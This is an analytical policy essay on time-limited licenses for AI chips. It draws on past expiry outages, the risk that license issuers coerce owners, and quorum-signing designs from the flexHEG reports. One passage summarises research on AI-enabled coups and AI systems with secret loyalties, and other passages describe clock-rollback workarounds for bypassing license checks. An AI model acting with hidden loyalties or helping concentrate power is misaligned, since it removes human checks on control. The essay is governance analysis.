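VMware makes hypervisors, programs that run many virtual machines on one physical server. It released Update 2 for its ESX 3.5 hypervisor at the end of July 2008, according to InternetNews' *VMware May Be Hit Hard by Hypervisor Error*. When a server's clock reached midnight on 12 August, the update treated the customer's paid license as expired. Test versions had contained a time limit to make sure customers moved on to the finished product. VMware admitted in *Current status on ESX/ESXi 3.5 Update 2 issue* (2008) that it had mistakenly left the limit in the released version.

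Kilham (2008), writing from Australia, where the date changed early, reported in *BIG bug in ESX 3.5 Update 2* that virtual machines already running kept running. But customers could not start a machine, wake a suspended one or move one to another server. The screen showed only "Internal Error", and Kilham's company took a couple of hours to trace the fault and resume work by setting the servers' clocks back to 10 August. VMware warned that changing the clock could break databases, mail servers and other programs that depend on the correct time.

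VMware aimed to release a patch by 6 p.m. Pacific time on 12 August, 35 hours after that date began in eastern Australia, and released it that night. eWeek's *VMware Fixing Flaws Found After ESX, ESXi 3.5 Update Problems* says it is unclear how many customers had problems. One administrator in Kilham's thread was responsible for more than 500 virtual machines.

A month later, VMware's chief executive, Paul Maritz, told customers that the company had permanently removed this kind of time limit from its enterprise products (The Register, 2008). A license issuer cannot remove every time limit, since expiry is the purpose of the license, but it can require that the chip's firmware contain no others.

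ESX checked its expiry date only when a virtual machine started or moved, so Foster's boot lock is the closest equivalent for chips. Petrie's chips meter their allowance continuously, so a similar firmware mistake could also stop jobs already in progress.

### Ericsson, December 2018

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular party, and it usually has an expiry date. Ericsson had embedded one in software that manages phones' connections to mobile networks. When the certificate expired on 6 December 2018, the software failed. Ericsson's *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018) traces the failures to two versions of the software, used by customers in several countries.

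In Britain, the failure hit the operator O2 at 4:30 a.m. *O2 network outage* (2019), by the regulator Ofcom, says it affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers, as well as customers of other companies that use its network. At times they could not use mobile data, make calls or receive messages. O2 and Ericsson took about 12 hours to find a fix, then restored service in stages to avoid overloading the network. The last 4G service returned at 3:12 the next morning, almost 23 hours after the failure.

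SoftBank's network in Japan failed nine minutes after O2's. SoftBank (2018) reports that the fault hit every Ericsson packet switch in its Tokyo and Osaka centers. According to the company's presentation to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the centers backed each other up but ran the same software, so neither could take over, and about 30.6 million lines were affected. Phones switched to the older 3G network, which still worked, and overloaded it. The ministry's *電気通信事故に関する適切な対応及び報告について（指導）* (2019) notes that the service also carried emergency calls.

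SoftBank's engineers first disconnected some transmission equipment, which did not help. They took two and a quarter hours to identify the switches as the likely cause, then went back to an older version of the software and had the whole network working after 4 hours and 25 minutes. O2 found its fix about seven hours after SoftBank fully recovered, although both were Ericsson customers.

Ofcom found that O2 had not broken any rules. Nobody had told O2 that the software contained an embedded certificate, and O2's acceptance tests were not designed to find one. The regulator now expects operators to ask suppliers how they manage certificates.

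The incident is evidence about forgotten expiry dates in general, because the certificate was not a license and Ericsson was not trying to restrict anyone's use of the software. Petrie's chips are less exposed to this danger because they count clock cycles instead of checking a calendar. But the issuer's servers would need certificates for their network connections, and a system that uses attestation would also need them for the chips.

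### Chromecast, March 2025

A Chromecast plays video or music from a phone on a television or speaker. Each device has a certificate that proves it is genuine, signed by a Google certificate authority that has its own certificate. According to Thomson (2025), the authority's certificate for the second-generation Chromecast and the Chromecast Audio expired on 9 March 2025 at 16:44 UTC, after ten years. The hardware still worked, but the system no longer accepted it as genuine. PhoneArena's *Is your Chromecast still dead after last week's outage?* (2025) quotes an e-mail in which Google confirms that the expired certificate was the cause.

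According to *Chromecast chaos* (Cluley, 2025), the error message called the Chromecast an "untrusted device" and suggested that its firmware might be out of date. Many owners responded with a factory reset, which erases a device's settings. One said that Google's troubleshooting page had recommended a reset. On 10 March, Google (2025) asked owners not to reset their devices.

Google began sending out a firmware update on 13 March and expected it to reach all devices the next day, about five days after the expiry. Google did not say how many devices there were. The update reached only devices with an internet connection, and a reset device could not connect until its owner set it up again. The expired authority blocked that setup, so Google also had to change the phone app that performs it. The new app reached all users on 20 March, 11 days after the expiry. Some owners had got around the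 problem by setting a clock back to 7 or 8 March.

An AI chip could have the same problem if an issuer checked the chip's certificate before each renewal. Once the chipmaker's certificate authority expired, the issuer's server would reject every genuine chip of that generation as a possible fake. The chipmaker should therefore choose an expiry date well after it expects the last chip to go out of use.

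### One date for every device

The usual protections against an outage do little when systems share an expiry date or faulty code. A second data center did not help SoftBank, and a second license server running the same faulty code would refuse the same chips. Staggering owners' license periods would not help either if a certificate in the firmware expired for all of them at once.

The amount of lawful work lost to an expired certificate depends on what the expiry blocks. The table applies the lengths of these incidents to the example cluster of 10,000 chips, assuming that all the seven-day licenses expire together and that chips halt when their licenses expire. The second and third columns assume the fault only prevents renewals, while the last assumes it stops the chips directly.

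| Length of the fault | Average loss, renewal at expiry | Average loss, renewal three days early | Loss if the fault stops the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours 25 minutes (SoftBank) | 24 chip-days | none | 1,800 chip-days |
| 20 hours (Windows) | 480 chip-days | none | 8,200 chip-days |
| 23 hours (O2) | 640 chip-days | none | 9,500 chip-days |
| 5 days (Chromecast) | 17,900 chip-days | 5,000 chip-days | 50,000 chip-days |
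| 11 days (Chromecast after a reset) | 75,000 chip-days | 60,000 chip-days | 110,000 chip-days |

A fault that lasts less than a day costs 15 to 75 times as much if it stops the chips directly as it does if it only blocks renewals. A chip with a valid license should therefore keep working even if another certificate in the system has expired. This would give thieves no more than the license already allows.

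The manufacturer can also look for forgotten expiry dates before they cause failures. Setting a test server's clock forward by a year would probably have exposed VMware's time limit, which took effect about two weeks after release, and Ericsson's certificate, which expired after SoftBank had used the software for nine months. For expiry dates that the manufacturer cannot avoid, it could give a few test chips certificates that expire a month before the certificates on other chips.

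VMware's customers got a little of this protection by accident. Ericsson's certificate expired everywhere at once, but ESX used local time, so its fault reached Australia many hours before America. Ullrich's *VMWare ESX 3.5u2 Errors* could therefore warn administrators elsewhere not to restart or move anything.

### Why restarting makes it worse

VMware's fault did not affect a running virtual machine until someone switched that machine off. Petrie's chips would have the same weakness by design, because they lose their allowance when the power goes off.

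Owners will be tempted to restart anyway, since people restart equipment that shows an error. The error messages "Internal Error" and "untrusted device" did not warn owners against this. A chip that cannot renew its license should report how much allowance it has left and warn the operator not to switch it off.

Automatic systems need the same instruction. VMware's load balancer kept trying to move virtual machines between servers during the fault, and an administrator in Kilham's thread advised others to switch it to manual. In an AI cluster, the software that restarts failed servers should stop doing so while the license issuer is unreachable, and operators should postpone planned reboots.

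### Repairs that need what has failed

VMware's patch required customers to move running machines to another server or switch them off, but moving machines was one of the functions that had failed. Customers could move them only to a server without the fault or to one with its clock set back. In a later notice, relayed in NTPRO.NL's *VMware is experiencing a delay in releasing the new version of ESX/ESXi*, VMware said its engineers had not found a reliable way around this. Owners of reset Chromecasts had a similar problem, because the devices could not connect without an update that they needed a connection to download.

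A halted chip must therefore still be able to accept a license or a firmware update, and the update must not depend on the certificate it replaces. This needs particular care in Petrie's circuit design, where the security blocks may control how data moves through the chip. If they block the path that carries nonces out and licenses in, a halted chip can never restart.

Customers also worked around the failures in ways that a secure chip would have to prevent. VMware and Chromecast owners set their clocks back, and SoftBank reinstalled old software. Thieves would try both methods, and Microsoft describes pirates who extended Windows Vista's grace period to the year 2099. Old firmware may also contain a security hole that the manufacturer has since closed. The better a chip blocks these workarounds, the more its lawful owner depends on the issuer to fix a mistake.

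During the VMware fault, customers asked whether the company could open a "licensing backdoor". VMware replied that its code had none. A chip issuer could create one by signing an emergency license that works on every chip, but a smuggler with a copy could use it on every chip too. Signing a separate short-term emergency license for each chip would be safer, if the issuer can still sign licenses.

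Recovery can also overload the issuer. If a fault left a million of Petrie's newer chips, each with 1,000 security blocks, without licenses, the issuer would have to sign a billion licenses, one for each block. At 100,000 signatures a second, that would take nearly three hours. The issuer could restore chips in stages, as O2 did with its customers, but it should restore each cluster as a whole, because a synchronized job cannot run on only half its chips.

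### When a grace period does not help

A grace period that starts only when a chip loses contact with the server doesn't help when the server wrongly refuses the chip. The Windows fault hit computers that were in contact with Microsoft, and they lost features at once. A customer who commented on Microsoft's update suggested leaving all features on for about three days after a failed check and then checking again automatically. That would have kept the features on throughout the 20-hour fault. For chips, the same rule would also give thieves about three more days of use after a justified refusal.

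A grace period gives the issuer time to correct a mistake only if the issuer knows about it. Microsoft learned of the validation fault from forum posts and calls to customer support. An issuer could find such a fault much sooner by requesting a license for one of its own test chips every few minutes and checking that the chip accepts it.

The warning also has to reach the owner. VMware's *Updated U2 releases out; letter from Paul; build numbers* (2008) acknowledges reports that some customers never received the company's e-mails about the patches. O2 did not know there was a certificate to watch. If Ericsson's software had allowed a seven-day grace period after the expiry but only recorded the warning in a log that nobody read, the networks would still have failed, on 13 December.

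## Refused renewals as a means of coercion

In August 2007, Microsoft's servers rejected genuine copies of Windows by mistake. A license issuer could deliberately refuse to renew the licenses of genuine chips, and the owner would find this just as hard to get around as a mistaken refusal.

### How a renewal becomes a threat

Most threats take effort to carry out, such as sending police or blocking a shipment. A license issuer only has to leave a renewal request unsigned, which requires no access to the chips and no help from anyone near them. The issuer can also end the harm within minutes by signing, so an owner who gives in gets relief immediately. The issuer may not even have to state a demand. If it cut an owner's licenses from seven days to one without explanation, the owner would probably ask what it wanted.

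Because each license names one chip, the issuer can refuse renewals to one company or one building while everyone else's chips keep working. Refusing a single chip is enough to interrupt a synchronized job. An issuer could hold up a job repeatedly by turning down a few chips every day and blaming database errors. License applications may also state what the chips are for, which would let the issuer time a refusal for the last week of a training run.

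This kind of dependence can exist without a hidden switch. *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, by Kellerman, says that the United States cannot remotely disable the F-35 fighter jets it sells to allies, despite rumors that it can, but that the jets need constant maintenance, software updates and targeting data. A former American defense official says the United States could withhold these. A chip license creates a similar dependence, except that the license expires within days and on a known date.

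### What gives the threat force

A refusal starts to hurt the owner when the hold-out time (the remaining allowance plus any grace period) ends, and continues to until the owner finds other chips. Suppose the owner of the example cluster needs 90 days to replace its computing. With seven-day licenses renewed at expiry and no grace period, the hold-out time averages 3.5 days. The cluster then stands idle for 86.5 days and loses 865,000 chip-days. At $2 per chip per hour, that is about $41.5 million, before counting any customers who leave. If the owner believes the issuer will carry out the threat, it is cheaper to give in to any demand that costs less than this, at least the first time.

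Whether 90 days is realistic depends on where the owner is. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who found that only 30 countries host public cloud regions with GPUs. The United States and China together had 49 such regions and the rest of the world had 52. The paper also cites Epoch AI, a research organization, which estimates that about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance is in the United States and 15% is in China. An owner anywhere else may therefore have to rent replacements from companies that answer to the government that refused the license. Buying new chips does not help if they need the same issuer's signature.

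Kellerman argues that letting American authorities disable chips remotely would give the United States enormous power, and Europe could not quickly escape that power. The European Union wants 20% of the global chip manufacturing market by 2030 but is on course for 11.7%.

An issuer has more reason to hesitate if it depends on its victim. Europe has some leverage because the Dutch company ASML is the only producer of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But if Europe stopped exporting these machines, existing factories could continue for some time with the ones they have, while AI chips in Europe would halt within a week if the issuer refused to renew their licenses. The issuer would be more restrained if, for example, its government's computing ran in the victim's data centers. Its own need for licensed chips does not restrain it, because it can sign its own licenses.

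### Stolen harvesters in Chechnya

No issuer has coerced anyone with an AI chip license, because no such licensing system is in use. The closest evidence comes from sellers who kept some control over equipment or services after the sale, some of whom used it to protect their own goods.

CNN reported that Russian troops in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol took 27 farm machines, including combine harvesters, from Agrotek, a John Deere dealership, in spring 2022. The machines were worth nearly $5 million. Their GPS receivers showed that some went to a nearby village and others to Chechnya, more than 700 miles away. When the thieves tried to start the harvesters in Chechnya, they found that somebody had locked them remotely.

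CNN's account relies on one unnamed contact in Melitopol and does not identify who locked the machines. Farm Equipment (2022), a trade magazine, credits the dealership with locking them, but its article draws on CNN's, so it isn't independent confirmation. CNN also doesn't report whether anyone locked the machines in the nearby village.

This was a version of event B, and the lock worked as its designers would want. The machines still had some value, since the contact said that the thieves had found consultants to try to bypass the lock and could always sell spare parts. The lock did not coerce a lawful owner, because the machines had been stolen from a dealer. But a seller who can lock a stolen harvester can probably also lock one that a farmer has paid for.

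### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

Nayara Energy was a paying customer when it lost its Microsoft services for about eight days in July 2025. It runs a refinery in Gujarat and has about 8% of India's refining capacity, according to PTI's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of Nayara.

On 18 July, the EU adopted new sanctions against Russia that included Nayara. The sanctions froze its assets within the EU's jurisdiction and prohibited people and companies there from giving it money or "economic resources". Reed Smith's *EU-nough Russian oil* (2025) notes that the freeze applied from 19 July with no wind-down period.

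Microsoft halted its services to Nayara, an Indian refiner under EU sanctions, on 22 July. Employees' Outlook e-mail and Teams accounts stopped working, according to Verma (2025), in *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner Nayara takes Microsoft to court over outage*. Nayara said that it had paid for its licenses in full and that Microsoft had given no notice. It turned to Rediff.com, an Indian provider, so that its staff could communicate. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* reports that Rediff could not retrieve the staff's earlier e-mails and data.

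Nayara also asked the Delhi High Court for an interim order restoring the services. The judge issued notice to Microsoft on 28 July. At the next hearing, two days later, the court learned that Microsoft had already restored the services. Thyagarajan (2025), in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*, reports that the judge let Nayara withdraw its petition and return to court if it had further grievances. Nayara's refinery cut production during this period, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts.

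The legal basis for the suspension was unclear. *When Governments Pull the Plug* (Christakis, 2025) finds no public evidence that the EU ordered Microsoft to suspend or restore the services. The European Commission's guidance treats services as economic resources, so Microsoft's staff or subsidiaries in Europe might have broken the law by continuing to provide them. Christakis thinks the company probably suspended them first out of caution and then looked for a lawful way to resume. Nayara objected that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension, and the Indian government said it does not recognize unilateral sanctions.

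| | Melitopol machinery, 2022 | Nayara Energy, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Thieves holding a dealer's stock | A paying customer |
| Legal basis | Theft of the machines | EU asset freeze, of disputed reach |
| Warning | None reported | None, according to Nayara |
| Remedy | Bypass the lock or sell parts | Court petition, substitute provider |
| Time to restoration | No restoration reported | About eight days |

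Microsoft asked Nayara for nothing, so this wasn't coercion in the usual sense, but to Nayara it looked the same as a deliberate shutdown. A government that can punish an issuer may be able to cut off a chip owner without holding the signing key or giving an order. This risk is greatest when the issuer is a multinational company, because it faces possible penalties in every country where it has staff or assets.

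Christakis also describes interruptions that ended differently. Adobe announced in October 2019 that it would shut down its online services in Venezuela because of an American executive order, and within weeks it obtained a US government license to restore them. Other banks blocked Amsterdam Trade Bank's accounts and technology suppliers withdrew after the United States and Britain sanctioned its Russian parent in 2022, and the bank went bankrupt while still solvent. A company that sells only AI services could likewise fail before the issuer of its chip license reverses a refusal to renew.

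Microsoft has since promised public-sector and critical-infrastructure customers in India clearer notice, ways to escalate disputes, and legal action where appropriate to preserve access to their data (Outlook Business' *Microsoft Revamps Governance Model for India's Public Sector after Nayara Dispute*). Notice would help a chip owner less. If an issuer promises 30 days' warning but the chip holds only seven days of allowance, the owner still has to rely on the issuer to keep signing renewals for the rest of the month.

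### China's questions about the H20

On 31 July 2025, the day after Nayara withdrew its petition, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia and raised the possibility that the H20, an AI chip Nvidia sells in China, could be shut down remotely. The regulator demanded that Nvidia explain "backdoor" risks, meaning hidden ways to access or control the chip, and provide supporting documents. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) cites China's laws on network security, data security and personal information as the legal grounds.

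The Chinese regulator pointed to American lawmakers who wanted tracking functions in exported chips. It also claimed that American AI experts had described Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely as mature, according to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips*. Nvidia told AP, in *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*, that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Ansari found in April 2026 that published research contained no working prototype of a hardware off-switch, which also casts doubt on the regulator's claim about remote shutdown.

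The suspicion may have cost Nvidia sales anyway. By 12 August, Chinese authorities had sent notices to various firms discouraging them from using the H20, especially for government or national security work (Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025)). China had another motive, since it wants its companies to buy domestic chips. Whatever the motive, a buyer that fears a future refusal can reduce its dependence on the chips before any license exists, and the issuer loses the leverage it might have had.

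### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia argued against kill switches in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in early August. A kill switch lets an outsider disable a device remotely. The company argues that building kill switches into chips would help hackers, because anyone who gained control of the mechanism could disable every chip that has one. It points out that its processors are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars as well as AI data centers.

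Chip licenses reduce this danger but do not remove it. Petrie's chips have no "off" command for an attacker to send. Someone who steals the signing key can license stolen chips, but to stop lawful ones they would have to block renewals or destroy every copy of the key, and the chips would still run until their allowances were used up. The key is still a single point of failure for the whole system. Ansari adds that the flexHEG design has another inside each chip's enclosure, because a single processor does all the enforcing. Petrie's design avoids the second problem by using thousands of security blocks, but these are harder to protect physically. A license could apply only to data-center chips, which would exempt scanners and cars, but a hospital may well depend on a data center too.

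Nvidia cites the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993, as a historical example. The chip encrypted communications but let the government hold keys to decrypt them. Researchers found serious flaws, and government access made users distrust the system. The comparison is imperfect because a license issuer can only stop the chip and cannot read anything on it. The two cases are more alike in the damage to trust, as the H20 episode suggests.

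Supporters of hardware controls often respond to accusations of secrecy by proposing open designs. For a related scheme that sets fixed caps on computation, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends open-source designs for the secure processor and its enclosure so that every party can inspect them. A chip license with a public design is not a hidden backdoor, but an owner can learn from the design only how the chip will respond to a refused renewal, not when the issuer will refuse one.

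Nvidia's comparison with cars is harder to answer. It likens a kill switch to a dealership keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake in case the dealership decides the customer shouldn't be driving. Nvidia accepts monitoring software and features such as remote wipe on a phone, because the user knows about them and controls them. Its own virtual GPU software slows down when a license lapses, but the customer can run the GPU without that software, whereas the owner of a licensed chip would have no way to use the chip without the licensing.

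The best reply is that an AI chip is not much like a car. In a 2025 paper that Kellerman discusses, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang liken AI chips to weapons of mass destruction and propose that a chip could deactivate itself or limit its functions if it moves to an unauthorized area. People who accept that comparison will find an owner's loss of control reasonable, but those who see AI chips as ordinary business equipment will not, and better engineering cannot settle that disagreement.

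Nvidia's opponents in the debate over the Chip Security Act mostly did not defend licensing. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the group doesn't want kill switches either, and that the bill's text rules out reading it as requiring one. This is a good defense of location checks, but it concedes Nvidia's point about disabling chips. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reports that some experts still fear location checks would lead to more intrusive controls. The fear has some basis, since Representative Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, also wanted chips that won't boot without a license.

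### Renewal as a pause button

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (September 2025) treats the power that Nvidia warns about as the main benefit. It proposes that a national regulator or treaty body approve renewals, perhaps automatically in normal times. If AI development became too dangerous, the authority would stop approving them, and chips already in use around the world would run out of allowance.

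The purpose is to prevent training runs that could produce an AI system nobody can control. The paper gives 10^25 arithmetic operations as an example of a ceiling, which a panel of experts would revise as training became more efficient. If each chip in the example cluster achieved 400 trillion operations a second, the cluster would reach that ceiling in 29 days. After a refusal, it could complete at most a quarter of such a run with seven-day licenses, but the whole run with a hold-out time of 30 days.

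A pause needs a short hold-out time, which also makes an owner easy to coerce. The chip responds the same way whether the issuer refuses renewals to everyone whose computing exceeds a published limit, as it would in a pause, or refuses one owner to get something it wants.

The paper does little to separate legitimate refusals from coercive ones. Under its proposal, the authority could deny renewals because of "current risk levels", the owner's legal status or a failure to follow safety rules. An honest regulator needs some of that discretion, since nobody can list every danger in advance, but a dishonest one could use it to justify almost any refusal. A fixed cap for all chips would leave less room for abuse, but it could not be used to respond to an emergency unless somebody could change it.

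### Seizing power within a country

An owner's own government could also abuse the power to refuse renewals. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group seize power, even in an established democracy. Coups have traditionally needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. If AI systems could do their work, the plotters would need far fewer people. They warn of AI systems loyal to a single leader, systems with secret loyalties, and a small group gaining exclusive access to the most capable AI.

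A faction could gain exclusive access to AI computing power by taking over the office that signs licenses. Suppose it has 10% of the country's AI chips. It keeps renewing its own licenses and stops renewing those of rival companies, the opposition, and any ministries or army units that might resist. If the other licenses expire evenly over a week, the faction has 18% of the working computing power after three and a half days and all of it after seven.

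The faction could prepare by shortening licenses, using a security threat as the excuse. With one-day licenses, all its rivals' chips would stop within a day. The rivals might also lose time looking for a technical fault, since a refusal looks like a server outage at first. In the Nayara case, Microsoft restored the services while a court was hearing the dispute. A court could order the faction to sign renewals, but the chips would still stop if the faction ignored the order.

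To withhold signatures, a faction needs only the few people who control the key. A faction with this much power could also cut off the electricity to its rivals' data centers or send the police, but those methods need engineers and officers on the spot, who may refuse to act or warn the victims. Chip licenses would thus remove the need for one more group's cooperation in a coup, which is the change that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear from AI in general. If licenses required a quorum, the faction would have to win over several key holders.

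The same power could also stop a coup. As long as the plotters did not control the issuer, an official could refuse to renew the licenses their AI systems depended on.

### Whether a milder response weakens the threat

The table applies each response to the example cluster, with seven-day licenses that the owner renews at expiry. One refusal lasts eight days, about as long as Nayara's suspension, and the other lasts 90 days, with no substitute chips in the meantime. The last column assumes the faction started with 10% of the country's working computing and gives its share after everyone else's licenses and grace periods have run out.

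| Response to a lapse | Average loss, 8-day refusal | Average loss, 90-day refusal | Faction's share of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 45,000 chip-days | 865,000 chip-days | 100% |
| Throttle to 1% | 44,600 chip-days | 856,000 chip-days | 92% |
| Throttle to 20% | 36,000 chip-days | 692,000 chip-days | 36% |
| Seven-day grace period, then halt | 700 chip-days | 795,000 chip-days | 100% |
| Logging only | none | none | 10% |

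Throttling chips to 20% of normal performance leaves most of the threat in place, because the owner still loses about $33 million worth of work over 90 days, compared with $41.5 million if the chips halt. Throttling to 20% does more to limit a coup, because the rivals together keep nearly two thirds of the country's working computing power. Throttling to 1% is little better than halting in either case.

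A seven-day grace period would prevent nearly all the loss from a refusal as short as Nayara's. It would help much less against an issuer prepared to wait, reducing the 90-day loss by only 8%. But the owner could use the extra week to save running jobs, rent some chips elsewhere and ask a court for an urgent order. In a coup, it would give rivals and the courts another week to remove the faction from the issuer's office while their computers still worked.

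If a chip only logs that its license has expired and keeps running, a supplier could not threaten to shut down chips already in use by refusing renewal, although it could still withhold new ones. Refusing renewal would also no longer pause a training run, because the developer could ignore the refusal and finish the run.

A grace period protects the owner only if the issuer cannot change it. Nvidia's virtual GPU customers get their grace period through software, and the 2024 chip design enforces licenses through firmware. An update can alter either one, so an issuer that planned to refuse an owner could first make the next renewal conditional on installing an update that removes the grace period. To prevent this, designers would have to fix the length of the grace period in the chip's circuits, where an update could not shorten it.

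## Renewal by several parties and a fallback instead of shutdown

A grace period fixed in a chip's circuits delays the effect of a coercive refusal to renew, but a single issuer still decides whether the chip runs after that. Designers could instead divide the power to renew among several parties, or let a chip without a license continue with work known to be harmless. The three-part flexHEG series of April 2025 discusses both ideas in detail. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* gives an overview, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers the engineering, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) covers treaties between states.

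### How flexHEG rules change and expire

The secure processor in a flexHEG device sits between the AI chip and the outside world, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, and can monitor everything that goes into and out of the chip. It might enforce a rule that forbids training a very large model unless it passes a safety test. If somebody breaks into the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the device's secret keys and may also permanently disable the chip by blowing its fuses.

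The rules are part of the processor's firmware, so changing them means installing new firmware. In their technical report, Petrie and Aarne give a short program that decides whether to accept it. The processor holds a list of authorized signers and their public keys, and accepts the new firmware if enough different signers on the list have validly signed it. A rewrite of the whole system might need a larger majority than a change to one number within an agreed range. An update can also change who may sign future updates and how many signatures those updates need.

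Owners could avoid a new rule by not installing the firmware that contains it, so each firmware version has a limited lifetime, measured by a clock in the device. The overview gives three months as an example. Aarne and Petrie suggest about one month for the earliest versions, which will probably need the most fixes. If a version expires before the owner installs a newer one, the device locks down or falls back to a more restrictive set of rules.

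This works much like a license, except that the same signed file serves every chip. A government that withholds its signature therefore stops its own chips too, and a mistake affects everyone. If the file's lifetime runs from the date of signing, it expires on the same day for all chips under the agreement, as happened with VMware's servers in 2008.

Three months is also slow, because an owner who dislikes a new rule can keep the old firmware until it expires. In that time, the example cluster could finish three 29-day training runs. Petrie and Aarne describe a faster method, in which the chip needs regular licenses and each license sets a minimum firmware version. Shorter licenses bring new rules into force sooner but make more work for operators. At sites that keep their chips off the internet, a one-way data link could carry licenses in without letting any data out.

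An issuer could use such licenses to force an owner to install an unwelcome update, but the update needs separate signatures. If one office issues licenses but four of five governments must approve firmware, the office cannot force owners to install firmware that fewer than four governments have approved.

### Sovereignty guarantees and mutual vetoes

Aarne and Petrie use "sovereignty guarantees" to mean assurances by a state that leads in AI that its AI development will not threaten other states' security, above all by undermining their nuclear deterrents. These are not promises to keep a state's chips running. The leading state might instead promise not to develop highly advanced missile defenses, or not to deploy powerful new offensive weapons. Other states would then have less reason to attack it preemptively, and it could keep most of the benefits of its lead.

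Such a promise is hard to verify, because nobody can list in advance every technology that could defeat a nuclear deterrent. By the time an unforeseen one appears, the other states may be too far behind to object effectively. Aarne and Petrie therefore think lagging states may prefer a "balance of power guarantee", which stops any state from getting far ahead.

In one version of this guarantee, which uses chip licenses, each bloc of states could disable much of the other's AI computing by refusing renewals. Aarne and Petrie do not expect the blocs to do this regularly. The design is meant to give a lagging bloc something to bargain with when it wants the leader to slow down or share its technology, though the same power is dangerous when a single issuer holds it.

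How well this works depends on what each side stands to lose. Suppose one bloc has two million licensed chips and the other has 200,000. If both refuse to sign, the larger bloc loses ten times as many chip-days, which gives the smaller one a strong bargaining position. But a bloc that could secretly bypass its own licenses could refuse to sign and lose almost nothing. Aarne and Petrie describe the same danger for expiring rules. A state that had disabled the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign the next update, and everyone else's chips would lock down.

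### Who may withhold a license

Aarne and Petrie call licenses a form of "discretionary enforcement", because the issuer decides case by case. They think this could help when a government reports that it has lost some chips, since other governments may suspect it of moving them to a hidden data center. If it could prove that nobody had renewed those chips' licenses, the other governments would have less to worry about.

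A region lock, which lets a chip run only near an authorized server, is harder to abuse because the servers' owner can choose where chips may run but cannot single out particular chips. The overview notes that this is true only if the chips contact the servers anonymously.

To limit abuse, Aarne and Petrie want agreements to cover only genuine threats to international security and only specialized AI chips, not people's personal devices. States could write these limits into national law. A treaty could also leave out enforcement. Owners would then use their chips to prove what they have done, and other states would respond if they refused. This is close to a logging-only approach and gives governments little new power to restrict anyone.

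Where a treaty does use licenses, Aarne and Petrie suggest that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough. An owner's chips would then stop only if all of those states refused to sign. The overview also mentions requiring signatures from all or a majority of a set of governments, to make them accountable to each other.

An owner under threat is safer when renewal requires approval from a majority of governments than when it requires approval from all of them. If all must approve, any one government can force a shutdown by refusing. Ansari writes that either rule could reduce any single party's control over shutdown, but this is true only of the majority rule.

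### The quorum trade-off

Suppose n parties hold keys and a license needs k signatures to be valid. Blocking a license then takes n − k + 1 refusals, because if only n − k parties refuse, the remaining k can still grant it. Aarne and Petrie give the number needed to block a license as n − k, which is one too few.

Adding the two numbers gives

k + (n − k + 1) = n + 1

With five parties, the number of signatures needed to grant a license and the number of parties needed to stop a chip by refusing to sign always add up to six, so each extra signature required reduces by one the number of parties needed to stop a chip. *Information-Theoretic Threshold Designated-Verifier Digital Signatures for Resource-Constrained Devices* (2026) gives the example of a large purchase that several employees must approve. Requiring only some of their signatures ensures that no single employee can block the purchase.

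The same arithmetic applies when a party is merely offline. Suppose each of five parties is unreachable 5% of the time, independently of the others. If all five must sign, renewal fails 22.6% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). If any three can sign, renewal fails only when at least three are unreachable, which happens 0.12% of the time.

In the last column of the table, each party also has an assumed 5% chance of signing a license it should not, perhaps because of a bribe, a threat or a stolen key.

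| Signatures required | Parties needed to block | Renewal fails | Improper license granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |

Requiring three signatures balances the two risks only because the table is based on an assumed 5% for both. If parties go offline far more often than they sign improperly, requiring two signatures may be better.

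With weekly renewals, requiring five signatures would cause about 12 failures a year, compared with one every 17 years if three were required. If each failure idled the example cluster for a day, the owner would lose about 118,000 chip-days a year with five signatures and 600 with three.

Renewing early helps if absences are short. If a party's absence on one day doesn't make it more likely to be absent the next, an owner who needs all five signatures and tries on three successive days will fail all three times in 1.2% of cases. But a party that is unreachable 5% of the time is away for 18 days a year. If those days are consecutive, trying three days in a row is little better than trying once.

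A quorum requirement also treats proper and improper refusals the same way. If an owner's government and its allies hold at least k keys, they can always renew the owner's licenses, so nobody else can coerce the owner or enforce a rule against it by refusing renewal. If they hold fewer than k, the other parties may be able to stop the owner's chips, whether or not they have a good reason.

Aarne and Petrie expect major states to worry that, under majority voting, the others could pass a rule that throttles a type of chip used mainly by one state. Each major state would therefore probably insist on enough votes to block new rules on its own, which would make it what Aarne and Petrie call an "approver".

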